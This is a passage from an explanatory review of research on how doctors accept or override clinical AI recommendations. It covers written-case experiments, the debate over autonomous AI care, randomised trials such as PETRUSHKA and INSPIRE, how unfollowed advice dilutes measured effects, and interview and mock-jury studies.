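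When the physician was wrong and the assistant right, physicians switched to the correct answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 percent if they didn't. When the physician was right and the assistant wrong, they kept their own answer 92 percent of the time if no source seemed to support the assistant, but only 35 percent if one did. Checking the sources gave physicians useful evidence, since the assistant was usually right when its sources supported it, but it misled them when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The researchers did not assign this support at random, though, and physicians who were already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously.

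### How the same doctors can make both errors

Chanda and colleagues' results also help to reconcile the Danish experiment with the others. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the assistant was right, and physicians did not follow the good advice in 61 of them. In another 48, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and physicians gave up their correct answer in 17. The same people showed both under-reliance and automation bias in the same session, but they were much more likely to accept good advice than bad.

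The design of an experiment largely determines which errors it can find. In Vinas and colleagues' Spanish experiment, the labels never carried any information, so any weight that doctors gave them was too much. The signal in Huang and colleagues' Danish experiment was informative by definition, so doctors were always wrong to ignore it. A doctor who moves partway towards any advice, whatever its quality, would therefore appear to rely on it too little in the Danish experiment and too much in the Spanish one.

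The experiments differ in other ways that probably matter. The Danish doctors regularly treat urinary infections and gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's result. The doctors diagnosing the invented disease saw the label first and knew nothing that could contradict it. Huang and colleagues also stated that the AI would be wrong for 40 percent of uninfected patients, whereas Vinas and colleagues said nothing about errors and Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. A positive or negative result is also less persuasive than a paragraph from a language model that cites an invented muscle test. None of the experiments varied all of these features together, so we can only guess how much each contributes.

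Doctors' general attitudes to AI seem to have little effect on whether they follow its advice. These attitudes did not predict how closely doctors followed the advice in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment or in Nagendran and colleagues' study. In Denmark, doubts about the particular tool predicted who used it, but familiarity with generative AI did not.

### The case for AI without a doctor

If doctors discount good advice and follow bad advice, perhaps they should not have the final say. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), an essay in the August issue of the medical journal JAMA, makes this argument. According to the essay, generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic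 disease. Emanuel and colleagues argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, letting doctors overrule it will tend to make care worse, because mistaken overrides will do more harm than helpful ones do good. They expect that by 2030 AI will be ready to do some of this work unsupervised.

The first part of the argument rests on direct comparisons of AI with physicians, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. Of 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system, on a limited budget for tests, solved about four times as many as physicians did, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In simulated consultations, physicians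 favourably rated 97 percent of the Google AMIE chatbot's efforts to draw out the patient's complaint and 50 percent of human doctors' efforts.

The evidence for the second part, that adding a doctor makes things worse, comes from studies comparing AI, doctors and both together. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, found that when people were better than the AI, the two together did better than people alone. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This is weaker than the result the essay needs, which is that the teams do worse.

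Trials with language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, on decisions about patients' care, access to GPT-4 improved physicians' scores, but they took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

The most detailed comparison for treatment is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which used 100 real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists through an electronic record system. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do. In a randomised experiment, 101 American generalists each wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources,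 two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked.

Doctors with access to AI wrote better plans than doctors without it, but many AI systems working alone did better still. Doctors with access fell short of these systems mainly because they often left out valuable actions that the model had suggested, and some never opened the tool. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it.

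Doctors also proposed valuable actions that the model had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that if doctors had added the model's good suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than either the doctors' or the model's. This is a best case, because it takes hindsight to know which suggestions were good. Still, it suggests that doctors and AI together could do better than AI alone. It also agrees with the theory of combined rules, in which adding the doctor's opinion never makes the best possible decision worse. When a doctor and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the problem is how their opinions are combined, and combining them differently might fix it.

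Emanuel and colleagues blame the losses partly on *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even when it is known to be more accurate. They also warn that doctors who rely on AI will lose skills, as endoscopists seem to have done after using AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Danish experiment supports the aversion explanation for about a third of its doctors. But the planted-error experiments suggest that doctors who trusted AI more would catch fewer of its mistakes, so their losses cannot all come from aversion.

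Two of the four authors stand to gain from the change they predict. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is also a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests do not make the cited comparisons wrong.

### Replies to the essay

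Robert Wachter, a physician, argues in his book that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote him as agreeing that, given "a curated set of facts", AI will often make better decisions than doctors, who may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that somebody has to curate the facts, and patients often don't know which details matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed far less well from laypeople's messages than from written cases.

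Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople in that study were relaying somebody else's case and got it wrong, for example by describing the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". They say a real patient talking to the AI would not have made that mistake, and they point out that AMIE takes a better history than doctors do. They are probably right about the Oxford study, but their answer does not cover facts that a patient would never think to mention and a chatbot would never ask about.

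Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco and one of Wu's co-authors, argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that most of the evidence measures steps in care, such as taking a history or following a guideline, rather than patients' health. Decades of quality improvement in hospitals, he says, have shown that better steps do not always lead to healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenya in which AI improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians wrote down but did not reduce treatment failures. This is a serious objection to claims that AI gives better care, whether alone or when used by doctors.

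The American Medical Association also rejected the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them, which is a question about preference rather than performance. He made a more substantial objection in IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese report that relays an article in *Wired*, where he said that some of the cited studies were only simulations and some even contradicted the essay's conclusions. The essay concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies.

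Others agree that AI may be more accurate but still want a doctor to decide. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports an article by Parsons and Rodman, who argue that a human must weigh the patient's individual circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome. Greater accuracy does not settle who should be responsible or liable, but researchers could test whether doctors weigh individual circumstances better than software does.

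### What written cases leave out

Written cases are a poor way to test it. Suppose researchers write up the patients from the frailty example as cases and give them to the software and to a doctor who recognises frailty 80 percent of the time. The cases can either mention frailty or leave it out.

| | Software alone | Doctor alone |
|---|---|---|
| In the clinic, with frailty missing from the record | 55% | 60% |
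| Written case that leaves frailty out | 55% | 55% at best |
| Written case that mentions frailty | 65% | 65% at best |

A written case gives the doctor and the software the same facts, so it can test how well each uses them but cannot show the value of knowing something extra. If the case omits frailty, the doctor cannot notice it, and every departure from treatment A lowers the expected score. If the case mentions frailty, the software can use it too. Either way, the doctor can at best match the software, although the same doctor would have done better than the software in the clinic.

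The claim that doctors spoil good advice therefore assumes that the doctor and the AI have the same facts. If they do, and the AI uses them better, overrides will almost inevitably do harm on average. In the clinic, the result also depends on whether the doctor's extra information is good enough to pass the break-even accuracy for overriding, which written cases cannot measure. Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine with chess, where AI playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. But in chess both players see the whole board, so the human has no extra information to add.

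Better models will not remove this limitation. Newer systems already outperform most of those in the essay's comparisons, so AI's lead on written cases has probably grown. That lead shows what doctors lose when they use the recorded facts badly, and the prescribing records also suggest that they do.

Doctors do some tasks entirely from written cases. A specialist who answers an electronic request for advice works only from the record, so Wu and colleagues' comparison is a fair test of that service. It is less fair to the doctor who sent the request, who had usually met the patient. Simulated consultations such as AMIE's are closer to real ones because the doctor or the chatbot has to ask for the facts. But the patients are played by actors, who can't have an unexpected rash or the grey look of someone about to collapse.

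Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best reply is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. The AI's recommendations were better on the whole, even though the physicians could have had private information.

That is better evidence than any written case, but some of the physicians may never have looked at the recommendations, which is different from overriding them. The study also compares the quality of recommendations, not patient outcomes. If the raters relied on the record, they might have marked a doctor down for acting on something only the doctor had seen.

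Emanuel and colleagues compare AI alone with doctors who can overrule it. The superoptimal rules described earlier are another arrangement, in which the software makes the decision but uses the doctor's inclination as an input. None of the experiments described here tested this third arrangement, so even if AI alone does beat doctors who can overrule it, that would not settle who should decide.

Written cases also lack the hurry and interruptions of a clinic, and they don't let doctors see how a patient responds before deciding what to do next. These differences could make automation bias either worse or better in practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested AI suggestions that arrived during spoken consultations, notes that most earlier randomised studies used static text or structured tasks.

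*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers a little evidence from real clinics on whether doctors simply copy what AI tells them. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. It did little better than chance, so there was no sign of wholesale copying. But the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly suggested what they were going to write anyway.

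## Randomised trials in patient care

In a trial with real patients, doctors can act on private information that written cases leave out. Researchers usually randomise whether doctors see the recommendations, then compare all the patients in one arm with all those in the other. Randomisation makes the two arms alike on average, even in characteristics nobody recorded, so confounding does not distort the comparison. But doctors and patients still decide whether to follow the advice, so the trial measures the effect of offering it, which can be much smaller than the effect of the recommended treatment.

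### How unfollowed advice dilutes an effect

Suppose software recommends a drug that raises patients' chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. In one arm, clinicians see the recommendation and 80 percent of patients get the drug. In the other, the software works out the same recommendation but hides it, and 20 percent get the drug anyway because their clinicians were already inclined to prescribe it. If seeing the advice never puts anyone off the drug, there are three groups of patients:

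- 20 percent would get the drug in either arm.
- 20 percent would get it in neither.
- 60 percent would get it only if their clinician saw the recommendation. Statisticians call these patients compliers.

The advice does not change treatment in the first two groups, so it should not change their recovery either. Compliers gain 10 points on average. The intention-to-treat effect, averaged over everybody, is therefore 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. In general:

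intention-to-treat effect = complier effect × difference between the arms in the share of patients who get the recommended treatment

Researchers can observe everything in this equation except the complier effect, so they can find it by division (6 / 0.6 = 10) without knowing which patients are compliers. Dividing by the acceptance rate, which is 80 percent here, would give the wrong answer because a quarter of the patients who accept would have got the drug without the advice.

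When doctors or patients do not follow the advice, the difference between the arms shrinks and a trial needs many more patients to detect it. Halving the random error takes four times as many patients, so detecting an effect of 6 percentage points instead of 10 takes (10/6)², or about 2.8, times as many. Suppose 50 percent of patients recover without a drug and 60 percent recover with it. If everyone followed the advice, a trial would need about 385 patients in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. If the share of patients taking the drug differed by only 60 points between the arms, the effect would be 6 points and each arm would need about 1,075 patients. If the advice changed treatment for only 10 percent of patients, the effect would be 1 point and the trial would need roughly 100 times as many patients as it would if everyone followed the advice.

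A hospital deciding whether to install the software needs the intention-to-treat effect, provided its clinicians would respond as those in the trial did. The complier effect is more relevant to a clinician deciding whether to follow a recommendation, but it covers only patients whose treatment the software changed. Most overrides involve patients who would get the drug in neither arm, and the trial cannot show how they would have fared on it. To test overrides, researchers would need a third arm in which clinicians had to follow the software. If patients did better in that arm than in the one where clinicians could override the software, the overrides were harmful on average. None of the trials below had such an arm.

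### When the calculation fails

Dividing by the difference in treatment assumes that advice affects patients only by changing whether they get the recommended treatment. But a prompt may also make a clinician review the case and stop another drug that was doing harm. Suppose this review raises recovery by 3 points for everyone in the advice arm. The intention-to-treat effect is now 9 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives 15, although the recommended drug still adds only 10. The error grows as fewer clinicians follow the advice. With a 10-point difference in treatment, the intention-to-treat effect is 1 + 3 = 4 points, and dividing by 0.1 gives 40.

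The calculation also assumes that advice never provokes the opposite choice, as when a patient refuses a drug because a computer suggested it. Suppose the advice leads 20 percent of patients to take a drug they would otherwise not have taken, and leads another 10 percent to refuse it when they would otherwise have taken it. The first group gains 10 points from the drug, and the second loses the 30 points it would have gained. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = −1 point. The advice raises the share of patients taking the drug by 10 percentage points, so dividing −1 by 0.1 gives an estimated effect of −10 points, and the drug appears harmful although it benefits both groups.

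In both examples, the intention-to-treat effect still correctly estimates the effect of offering the advice, but inferring the effect of the treatment from it fails. This also matters to anyone who trains a treatment rule on trial data with non-compliance.

Randomisation does not prevent bias when a trial compares patients in the advice arm whose clinicians followed the advice with those whose clinicians did not, because the choice to follow it was not random. Suppose the advice is to give a drug that has no effect. Clinicians give it to 80 percent of the advice arm, of whom 60 percent recover, and withhold it from the sickest 20 percent, of whom 30 percent recover. The drug seems to raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points. Yet 54 percent of the whole advice arm recover, the same as in the control arm, which has the same mix of patients. Maccabi's comparison of accepted and declined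 antibiotic advice has the same weakness, and it has no control arm that would reveal the bias.

### PETRUSHKA: choosing an antidepressant

PETRUSHKA is a web-based tool that helps patients and clinicians choose an antidepressant. Its developers built its prediction models from randomised trials and health records, according to *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. The models use details such as symptom severity, earlier antidepressants and other illnesses to predict how each drug would perform for a patient. The patient also ranks side effects by how troublesome they would be, so these preferences are available to the tool. It then shows three drugs in ranked order, and the patient chooses one with the clinician's help, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022).

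In a trial published in JAMA in March 2026, Cipriani and colleagues randomised 540 adults with major depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Half used the PETRUSHKA tool, and the rest received whatever drug their clinician thought best. By eight weeks, 17 percent of the tool group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27 percent of the usual-care group. HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* gives the adjusted relative risk as 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Fewer patients in the tool group stopped because of side effects (9 percent, compared with 16 percent).

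A shortlist makes acceptance harder to define, because a patient who takes the third-ranked drug has accepted the list but overridden the ranking. The drugs each group received give a rough idea of how much the tool changed treatment. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) lists the three most common drugs in each group.

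| Tool group | Usual-care group |
|---|---|
| Mirtazapine, 29% | Sertraline, 52% |
| Escitalopram, 28% | Citalopram, 15% |
| Vortioxetine, 24% | Fluoxetine, 9% |

The three drugs on the left account for 81 percent of the tool group. The three on the right account for 76 percent of the usual-care group, so at most 24 percent of that group received a drug on the left. The tool therefore changed the drug for at least 57 percent of patients, and those who would have received the same drug anyway diluted its effect only modestly. If the change of drug explains the whole 10-point difference, it made patients whose drug changed at most about 18 points less likely to stop.

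The tool may also have helped in ways other than matching drugs to patients better. It got patients to think about side effects and take part in the choice, and people may persist longer with a drug they helped to choose. Cipriani told HCPLive that the trial could not separate the effect of better matching from that of shared decision-making. A blinded trial might have done so, but the researchers, quoted in Gratzer (2026), call one unethical because a sham tool would have recommended drugs at random. Researchers could instead ask every patient to rank the side effects and show the shortlist to only half of them, which would separate the effect of being asked from the effect of the algorithm's advice.

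The evidence on symptoms is weaker. Patients' own ratings did not differ significantly at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the tool group averaged 7.1 on a 0–27 depression scale, compared with 9.2 for usual care, and 4.6 on a 0–21 anxiety scale, compared with 5.8. Only 129 patients in each group, fewer than half of those randomised, supplied the depression score at 24 weeks. If patients who were doing badly dropped out more often from the tool group, the tool would look better than it was. Patients also knew which group they were in. Assessors who did not know found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks. The University of Oxford's announcement of the findings, *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*, omits the assessors' result.

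Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the tool's benefit appeared in primary care, where 16 percent of the tool group and 28 percent of the usual-care group stopped their drug, but not among psychiatrists' patients. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists need the tool less because they know more antidepressants. That is plausible, but only 33 of the 493 patients in the main analysis were psychiatrists' patients, far too few to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists. Subtracting the primary care figures from the totals shows that five of the 15 in the tool group stopped their drug, as did three of the 18 in usual care.

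### INSPIRE: antibiotics for urinary infection

PETRUSHKA involved patients in every decision, whereas the INSPIRE prompts described earlier interrupted clinicians who tried to order an extended-spectrum antibiotic for a patient at low risk of resistant infection. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) randomised 59 American community hospitals, 29 of which received the prompts. Clinicians could replace the order with ceftriaxone, a standard-spectrum drug, in one click. The software calculated risks at all 59 hospitals, so the researchers also knew which patients were at low risk in the hospitals without prompts.

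The trial measured days of extended-spectrum treatment during the first three days in hospital, counting each drug separately. Per 1,000 patient-days, the rate fell from 392 to 326 at hospitals with prompts and rose from 431 to 446 at the others. After allowing for variation between hospitals, the researchers estimated a relative reduction of 17.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11.2 to 23.2). Transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not differ significantly between the two groups.

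Yet clinicians who saw a prompt followed its advice to switch to a standard antibiotic for only 267 of 2,592 patients (10.3 percent). A hospital that tracked only the acceptance rate might have turned the prompts off.

Most of the change happened before any prompt appeared. Clinicians chose an extended-spectrum antibiotic first for 13.3 percent of patients at hospitals with prompts and 18.8 percent at hospitals without them. If the rate had been 18.8 percent at the hospitals with prompts, about 1,550 more of their patients would have started on these drugs, nearly six times the number who switched after a prompt. Those hospitals already used extended-spectrum antibiotics less before the trial, which probably explains part of the gap. Clinicians may also have learned from earlier prompts which patients were at low risk, or that ordering ceftriaxone avoids an interruption.

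Clinicians may also have learned from the extra education, monthly coaching calls and reports on their own prescribing that hospitals with prompts received. Gohil and colleagues believe the prompts mattered most, because the education and feedback were about the prompts and such measures usually take longer to work. They could not test this, because no hospital received the extra education and feedback without the prompts. The 17.4 percent is the effect of the whole package, so dividing it by the share of prompts that clinicians accepted would give a meaningless number.

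Private information about resistance cannot explain most of the overrides in the trial. Fewer than 6 percent of patients whom the algorithm rated low-risk had a culture that grew resistant bacteria. Patients whose clinicians wanted a stronger drug may have been at higher risk. But even if the rate among them was 18 percent, and clinicians overrode the prompt for every one of them, about four in five overrides would have been for patients whose cultures grew no resistant bacteria. Some clinicians may have understood the risk and been unwilling to accept even a 5 percent chance of an ineffective drug.

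### Trials that do not report whether clinicians followed the advice

Few trials give enough detail to work this out. Ismail and colleagues reviewed 20 randomised trials of decision support for patients with kidney disease, most of which tested hand-written rules. Five trials reported how often clinicians followed the advice, with figures from 17 to 74 percent. Two described it only in words, such as "low use", and four reported nothing about it. The review does not place the remaining nine in any of these groups.

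Without figures on how many clinicians followed the advice, it is hard to explain why similar software works in one hospital and not in another. Across four trials of dosing advice, patients were on average 1.76 times as likely to receive an appropriate dose with the software as without it. But results varied widely. The *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from 0.75 to 4.14, so a hospital could not be confident that the software would help. Differences in how many clinicians followed the advice could explain some of this variation, even if the advice was equally good everywhere.

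Relative effects can also obscure how much treatment changed. In a 2016 trial by Awdishu and colleagues, the share of appropriate prescriptions tripled, but only from 5.7 to 17 percent. In a 2010 trial by Terrell and colleagues, excessive doses fell from 74 to 43 percent. The relative increase in appropriate doses was smaller in the second trial, but the absolute change was nearly three times as large, at 31 percentage points compared with about 11.

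A 2024 trial by Samal and colleagues tested advice on high blood pressure in kidney patients. Clinicians took the recommended action in 49.9 percent of cases with the advice and 34.6 percent without it. They therefore accepted the advice in about half of cases, but it changed what they did in only about 15 percent. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, fell by 14.6 mmHg in the advice arm and 11.7 in the other. Dividing the difference of 2.9 by 0.153, the difference in the rate of recommended action, gives a complier effect (the effect in cases where the advice changed the action) of 19 mmHg, about twice what one blood-pressure drug usually achieves. Chance may have exaggerated the difference, or the advice may have improved care in ways that the measure of recommended actions did not capture.

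Missing figures on how often clinicians followed the advice are an even greater problem when a trial finds no effect. In 2025, Lim and colleagues tested machine-learning advice on anaemia drugs in 124 dialysis patients in Taiwan. Haemoglobin was on target about equally often in both arms (69.7 and 73.5 percent), and one patient died in each. The trial did not report how often clinicians followed the advice. They may have followed it and found it no better than their own judgement, ignored it, or planned to choose the same doses anyway. The first would be a reason to improve the algorithm, and the second to find out why clinicians ignored it.

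Even when researchers report how much clinicians used the software, a null result can be ambiguous. In the trial of the SHAKED emergency-department system, patients stayed as long with the software as without it, but physicians used it less as the trial went on. The average stay therefore doesn't show whether the software would have helped if they had kept using it.

### Effects that change with repeated use

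A doctor may respond differently to an algorithm's hundredth recommendation than to its first, and her decisions without advice may change too. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose measuring such changes directly. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

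Suppose researchers look at the 20th patient each doctor treats and count how many doctors choose correctly, depending on when they have had advice.

| Advice so far | Correct on the 20th patient |
|---|---|
| Never | 60% |
| For the first time, on this patient | 70% |
| On every patient, including this one | 66% |
| On every patient until this one | 55% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which is a difference between two of these rows:

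- The *immediate effect* compares advice for the first time with no advice ever, and is a gain of 10 points.
- The *habituation effect* compares advice on every patient with advice for the first time, and is a loss of 4 points.
- The *global effect* compares advice on every patient with no advice ever. It is the sum of the first two, a gain of 6 points.
- The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have just lost the advice with doctors who never had it. Here it is a loss of 5 points, which suggests that doctors have lost skill.

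The global effect alone would show that the software helps. The other three would also show that its benefit is fading and that doctors would do worse than before if it broke down. They would not show why the benefit is fading. Doctors might be accepting bad advice or ignoring good advice, so the researchers recommend interviewing them as well.

To estimate all four, they propose a *stepped double wedge* trial. Some clinicians always receive advice, some never do, some gain it at staggered times, and some lose it at staggered times. An ordinary stepped-wedge trial, a familiar design in hospitals, staggers only the starts. In INSPIRE, staggered stops could have shown whether clinicians kept choosing standard antibiotics after the prompts ended.

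Many trials instead randomise each patient, so the same doctor sees advice for some patients and not for others. This biases the estimate of the global effect if exposure to the advice changes how doctors respond to it. For example, suppose an algorithm is right about a yes-or-no decision 80 percent of the time, and long exposure makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In a trial that shows advice for half of the patients, doctors get half the exposure and become only 10 points more likely to agree. Agreeing instead of disagreeing raises the chance of a correct decision from 20 to 80 percent, so the trial underestimates the benefit by 0.10 × 60 = 6 percentage points. Alert fatigue causes the opposite bias. Doctors who see fewer alerts tire of them less, so the trial overestimates the benefit.

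The first of these calculations, which Wang and Baiocchi present as a model of growing automation bias, assumes that doctors cannot tell good advice from bad. Under that assumption, agreeing more often improves decisions as long as the algorithm is right more than half the time. If doctors have useful private information, agreeing more often could do harm. Their third model lets doctors learn when to trust the algorithm, and a trial that randomises patients understates the benefit in that model too.

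The double wedge removes this bias but gives less precise estimates, because fewer clinicians contribute to each comparison. In the researchers' simulations of growing automation bias, when exposure changed behaviour strongly, the design needed more than about 175 clinicians to estimate the global effect more accurately overall than randomising patients did. When exposure changed behaviour weakly, it needed more than about 3,678. The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and that clinicians do not influence one another. If colleagues discuss the software, researchers may have to randomise whole hospitals. With five time periods the design has ten schedules, so a trial with INSPIRE's 59 hospitals would have about six hospitals on each.

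## Interviews, surveys and mock juries: why clinicians follow or decline

Trials and usage logs can show that clinicians declined a recommendation, but they seldom show why. To find out, researchers watch clinicians reason through a case or ask them about it later. These studies have small samples, and their results depend on what clinicians are able and willing to explain.

### Sepsis doctors thinking aloud

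For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) followed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. They then asked 25 physicians near the end of their specialist training to talk through four sepsis cases from an American hospital's records. The physicians had to decide how much intravenous fluid to give, whether to remove fluid with diuretics, and whether to use vasopressors.

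Each physician had AI help with three of four cases, each time through a different one of seven interfaces. All seven drew on the 100 past patients whom a model rated most similar to the current one. One interface only recommended a treatment. The others showed unusual features of the case, the risk of death or of needing vasopressors, how that risk differed between treatments, or what other doctors had done.

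Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the physicians' reactions by what they did to the reasoning. A usage log would blur several of these differences.

| Reaction | Example | What a log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A physician who planned to withhold fluids saw that most doctors had done the same, and felt reassured | Accepted |
| Acceptance | A physician who would probably have started vasopressors sooner waited, as other doctors had | Accepted |
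| Adaptation | A physician put off a suggested second vasopressor to see whether fluids worked first | Overridden, or accepted late |
| Justified rejection | A physician disagreed that a patient would do best without vasopressors, looked for reasons to give them, and arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease | Overridden |

When physicians agreed with the software, its advice most often confirmed what they already thought. In one case, the software advised six physicians to wean a patient off a second vasopressor. All six agreed, but most of the physicians who did not get that advice had assessed the patient in much the same way. Physicians rarely adopted advice that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after their surprise at the advice had led them to a new explanation of the case.

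The software could also change a decision without recommending anything. One screen highlighted a patient's history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw it looked further and concluded that the valve problem had resolved and she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who had no AI for this patient gave more than a litre. If the screen had also recommended less fluid, a log would have recorded overrides, even though the software prompted the check that led to them.

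Just seeing a treatment mentioned may also have influenced physicians. For a man in his seventies with worsening breathing, 12 of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics considered them, and nine of those 12 prescribed them. One of the six physicians without AI considered diuretics. With so few physicians, the difference could be due to chance. The study did not measure whether any of these changes would have helped the patients.

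### What clinicians want to know

For straightforward decisions, the intensive-care physicians wanted software to confirm that they were following the guidelines. For complex decisions, they preferred figures on the outcomes of similar patients over a recommendation alone.

Mingels and Penders (2026) found a related gap between users and developers when they reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output in their normal work, and their needs varied with their role and setting. An overall accuracy figure gives a doctor little help in deciding whether an output applies to a patient with failing kidneys.

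The Dutch clinicians largely relied on their institutions to establish whether a system deserved trust, but reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. With only eight clinicians, the study cannot show how common this is. A clinician in that position who doubts a recommendation may have nobody to ask. They could follow it because the hospital approved the system, or just as easily ignore it because the hospital will not help if the recommendation is wrong.

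### Stated reasons and real ones

Some of the reasons in these studies involve information that the model lacked. The physicians who gave more fluid to the woman with the history of valve disease had read in her case notes that a recent heart scan showed no current problem, and scan results were not among the model's inputs. On the wards, doctors tested whether a patient would benefit from fluid by raising the patient's legs, using ultrasound, or giving a small dose and watching the response. Doctors also had aims that were not built into the software. In a neurological unit, for example, protecting the brain could matter more than meeting the blood pressure target in a sepsis protocol.

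Other reasons only resemble private information. The physician who suspected kidney failure caused by liver disease cited a blood test and a lack of urine, both in the record. The physician's interpretation of those facts may have been better than the model's, but it didn't draw on any additional facts. Another physician doubted that AI had enough data to treat patients with both conditions. That is distrust of the software, though it could be well founded.

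Habit and workload also played a part. The physician who had not thought of diuretics said they tended to watch and wait. Several senior doctors said their approach to fluids differed from their colleagues'. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors in early 2022 about hypothetical tools. One family doctor described clicking quickly through existing alerts "to get them out of my face". A psychiatrist expected to consult a diagnostic tool only after every other approach had failed, which would mean not using it for most patients.

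A clinician's stated reason may not be the real one. In many cases, the physicians in Sivaraman's study agreed with the AI but denied that it had influenced them. Some were surely right, since they had already made up their minds. But people cannot easily tell what they would have thought without a piece of information, so comparing physicians who saw diuretics mentioned with those who did not gives better evidence of influence than their own accounts. Some physicians also came up with new justifications for a surprising recommendation and then followed it. The study asked physicians to explain their thinking as if to a trainee, which may encourage such justifications.

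Statements about future behaviour have a similar weakness. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review of studies of physicians' views, reports that most say they would rely on their own or a colleague's judgement if it conflicted with an AI's recommendation. Yet in the experiments with written cases, many doctors gave up correct answers for an AI's wrong ones. The reasons that clinicians enter in alert logs are also doubtful, because "will monitor" sounds more respectable than "too busy". The TREWS logs showed a link between the time of day and the dismissal of sepsis alerts, and finding it did not depend on clinicians giving the hour as their reason.

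Researchers can test the reasons doctors give by varying the supposed cause. If doctors really override an algorithm's advice because of what they see at the bedside, they should override it less often, or less accurately, when they have only the patient's record. If workload is the real reason, overrides should rise with the number of patients waiting, even if doctors give other reasons.

### Mock juries and missed diagnoses

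Clinicians are also unlikely to write in a patient's record that they followed or declined a recommendation for fear of a lawsuit. Stroud's interviewees named legal liability among the risks of AI. To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The dispute is often about the breach, which depends on what a reasonable doctor would have done. An algorithm's advice can influence how a court answers that question.

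Bernstein and colleagues tested this influence in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in invented cases against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. Some participants read that no AI was involved. Others read that an AI had also missed the abnormality, or that it had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed.

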